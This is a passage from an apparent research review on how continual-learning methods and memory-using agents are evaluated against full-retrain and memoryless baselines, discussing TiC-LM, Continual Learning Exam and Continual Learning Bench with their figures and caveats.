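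Joint fine-tuning is a good reference for measuring what a method loses by learning the tasks in sequence. But it starts from the pretrained weights and leaves out the pretraining data, so it is itself a form of continued training. Comparing a method with it therefore can't show whether old weights make new tasks harder to learn, and joint fine-tuning may itself damage abilities outside the seven tasks. With LLaVA, the separate copies also did better than the joint model, so it is unclear which should be the upper reference.

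Researchers have done real full retrains of smaller models. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) divided web text from May 2013 to July 2024 into 114 monthly collections. They pretrained a model with 3 billion weights on the first month and updated it on each of the others in turn. For comparison, they trained seven models from random weights, each on all the months up to a cutoff, with the cutoffs about two years apart. They chose the settings using only the first ten months, following Cha and Cho.

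Each score in the next table is a model's prediction error on held-out text minus that of the last retrain. Lower is better, and zero means the model predicts as well as that retrain.

| Training | Tokens in total | Earlier months | Current month | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates without replay | 440 billion | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| Updates with half replay | 440 billion | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
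| Updates with half replay | 220 billion | 0.025 | 0.055 | 0.171 |
| Seven full retrains | 1,160 billion | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

With 440 billion tokens of training, the model updated with replay matched the retrained models on earlier months and beat them on current and later ones. It needed 2.6 times less training because it avoided seven retrains. But the last retrain used only 220 billion tokens, and with that budget the updated model was worse on every measure. The updated model does well on the current month partly because the newest retrained model can be almost two years old.

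Replaying old text made predictions worse on some subjects, much as old data can in a drifting stream. It improved predictions of the documentation for NumPy, a software library from the 1990s, but worsened them for PyTorch, which appeared in 2016.

Li and colleagues also ran a control to separate the effect of starting weights from that of data order. They started from the first month's weights and trained on the other 113 months together. On 22 general tasks, this model scored 49.9, against 50.6 for the last retrain and 50.1 for the best updated model. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from starting with text from 2013, but the evidence is weak because repeated runs of one method varied by about 0.3.

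### Agents that learn during use

Most agents that learn on the job keep their weights frozen and store their experience as text, so the equivalent of the frozen-model baseline is the same agent without its memory. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) lacks this baseline. It gives agents 120 professional tasks of five levels each, with memory carried over from task to task. The best of 17 agents passed 42.2 per cent of the levels with one attempt at each, and 47.7 per cent with a second attempt after feedback. The difference measures the value of the second attempt, and either score could come from general skill rather than from experience. The paper notes that isolating the effect of experience would take a matched run that resets the agent's memory before each task.

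The July 2026 study does compare agents with a frozen version. It had them complete chains of actions in web applications, such as creating an email label, renaming it and applying it to a message. ACE's notes raised a 32-billion-weight model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4 to 46.5 per cent. The notes were not tested on held-out chains, so the agent may have learned from the chains it was scored on. Fine-tuning raised the 8-billion-weight model's success rate from zero to 40 per cent, but the training examples were successful runs by larger models, so this is closer to being taught than to learning from its own experience.

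Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, run each agent twice on the same sequence of problems, once with its history and once starting afresh on every problem. They call the difference in reward the gain, and divide it by the room for improvement:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\bar r_{\text{with history}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{without}}}$$

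This gain has the same form as the share of the gap closed, with the highest possible reward in place of the full retrain. The best agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the prompt, had a gain of 25.4 per cent. Dedicated memory systems generally did no better, and some did much worse at a higher cost.

The gain, like the adaptation benefit, depends on how weak the reference is. When the same Claude model kept a notepad instead of its full history, its gain was still 18.2 per cent. On a second scale, which compares every agent with one fixed model, the notepad version scored only 3.5 per cent, against 22.3 for the full history. Part of the notepad's gain therefore seems to come from a poor starting point. Asawa and colleagues observe that, on questions about an unfamiliar database, the gain comes from the memoryless agent's failures, not from improvement by the agent with memory.

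The highest possible reward is also harder to reach than the performance of a full retrain. In one of the six tasks, an agent receives 90 radio scans and has to report which channels exist. Some channels are almost silent for the first 30 scans, but the scoring counts them from the beginning. Even a perfect learner would fall short of the maximum on those early scans, because reaching it would require knowledge of the future. A closer equivalent of the full retrain would be an agent that receives a correct list of all the channels detected so far.
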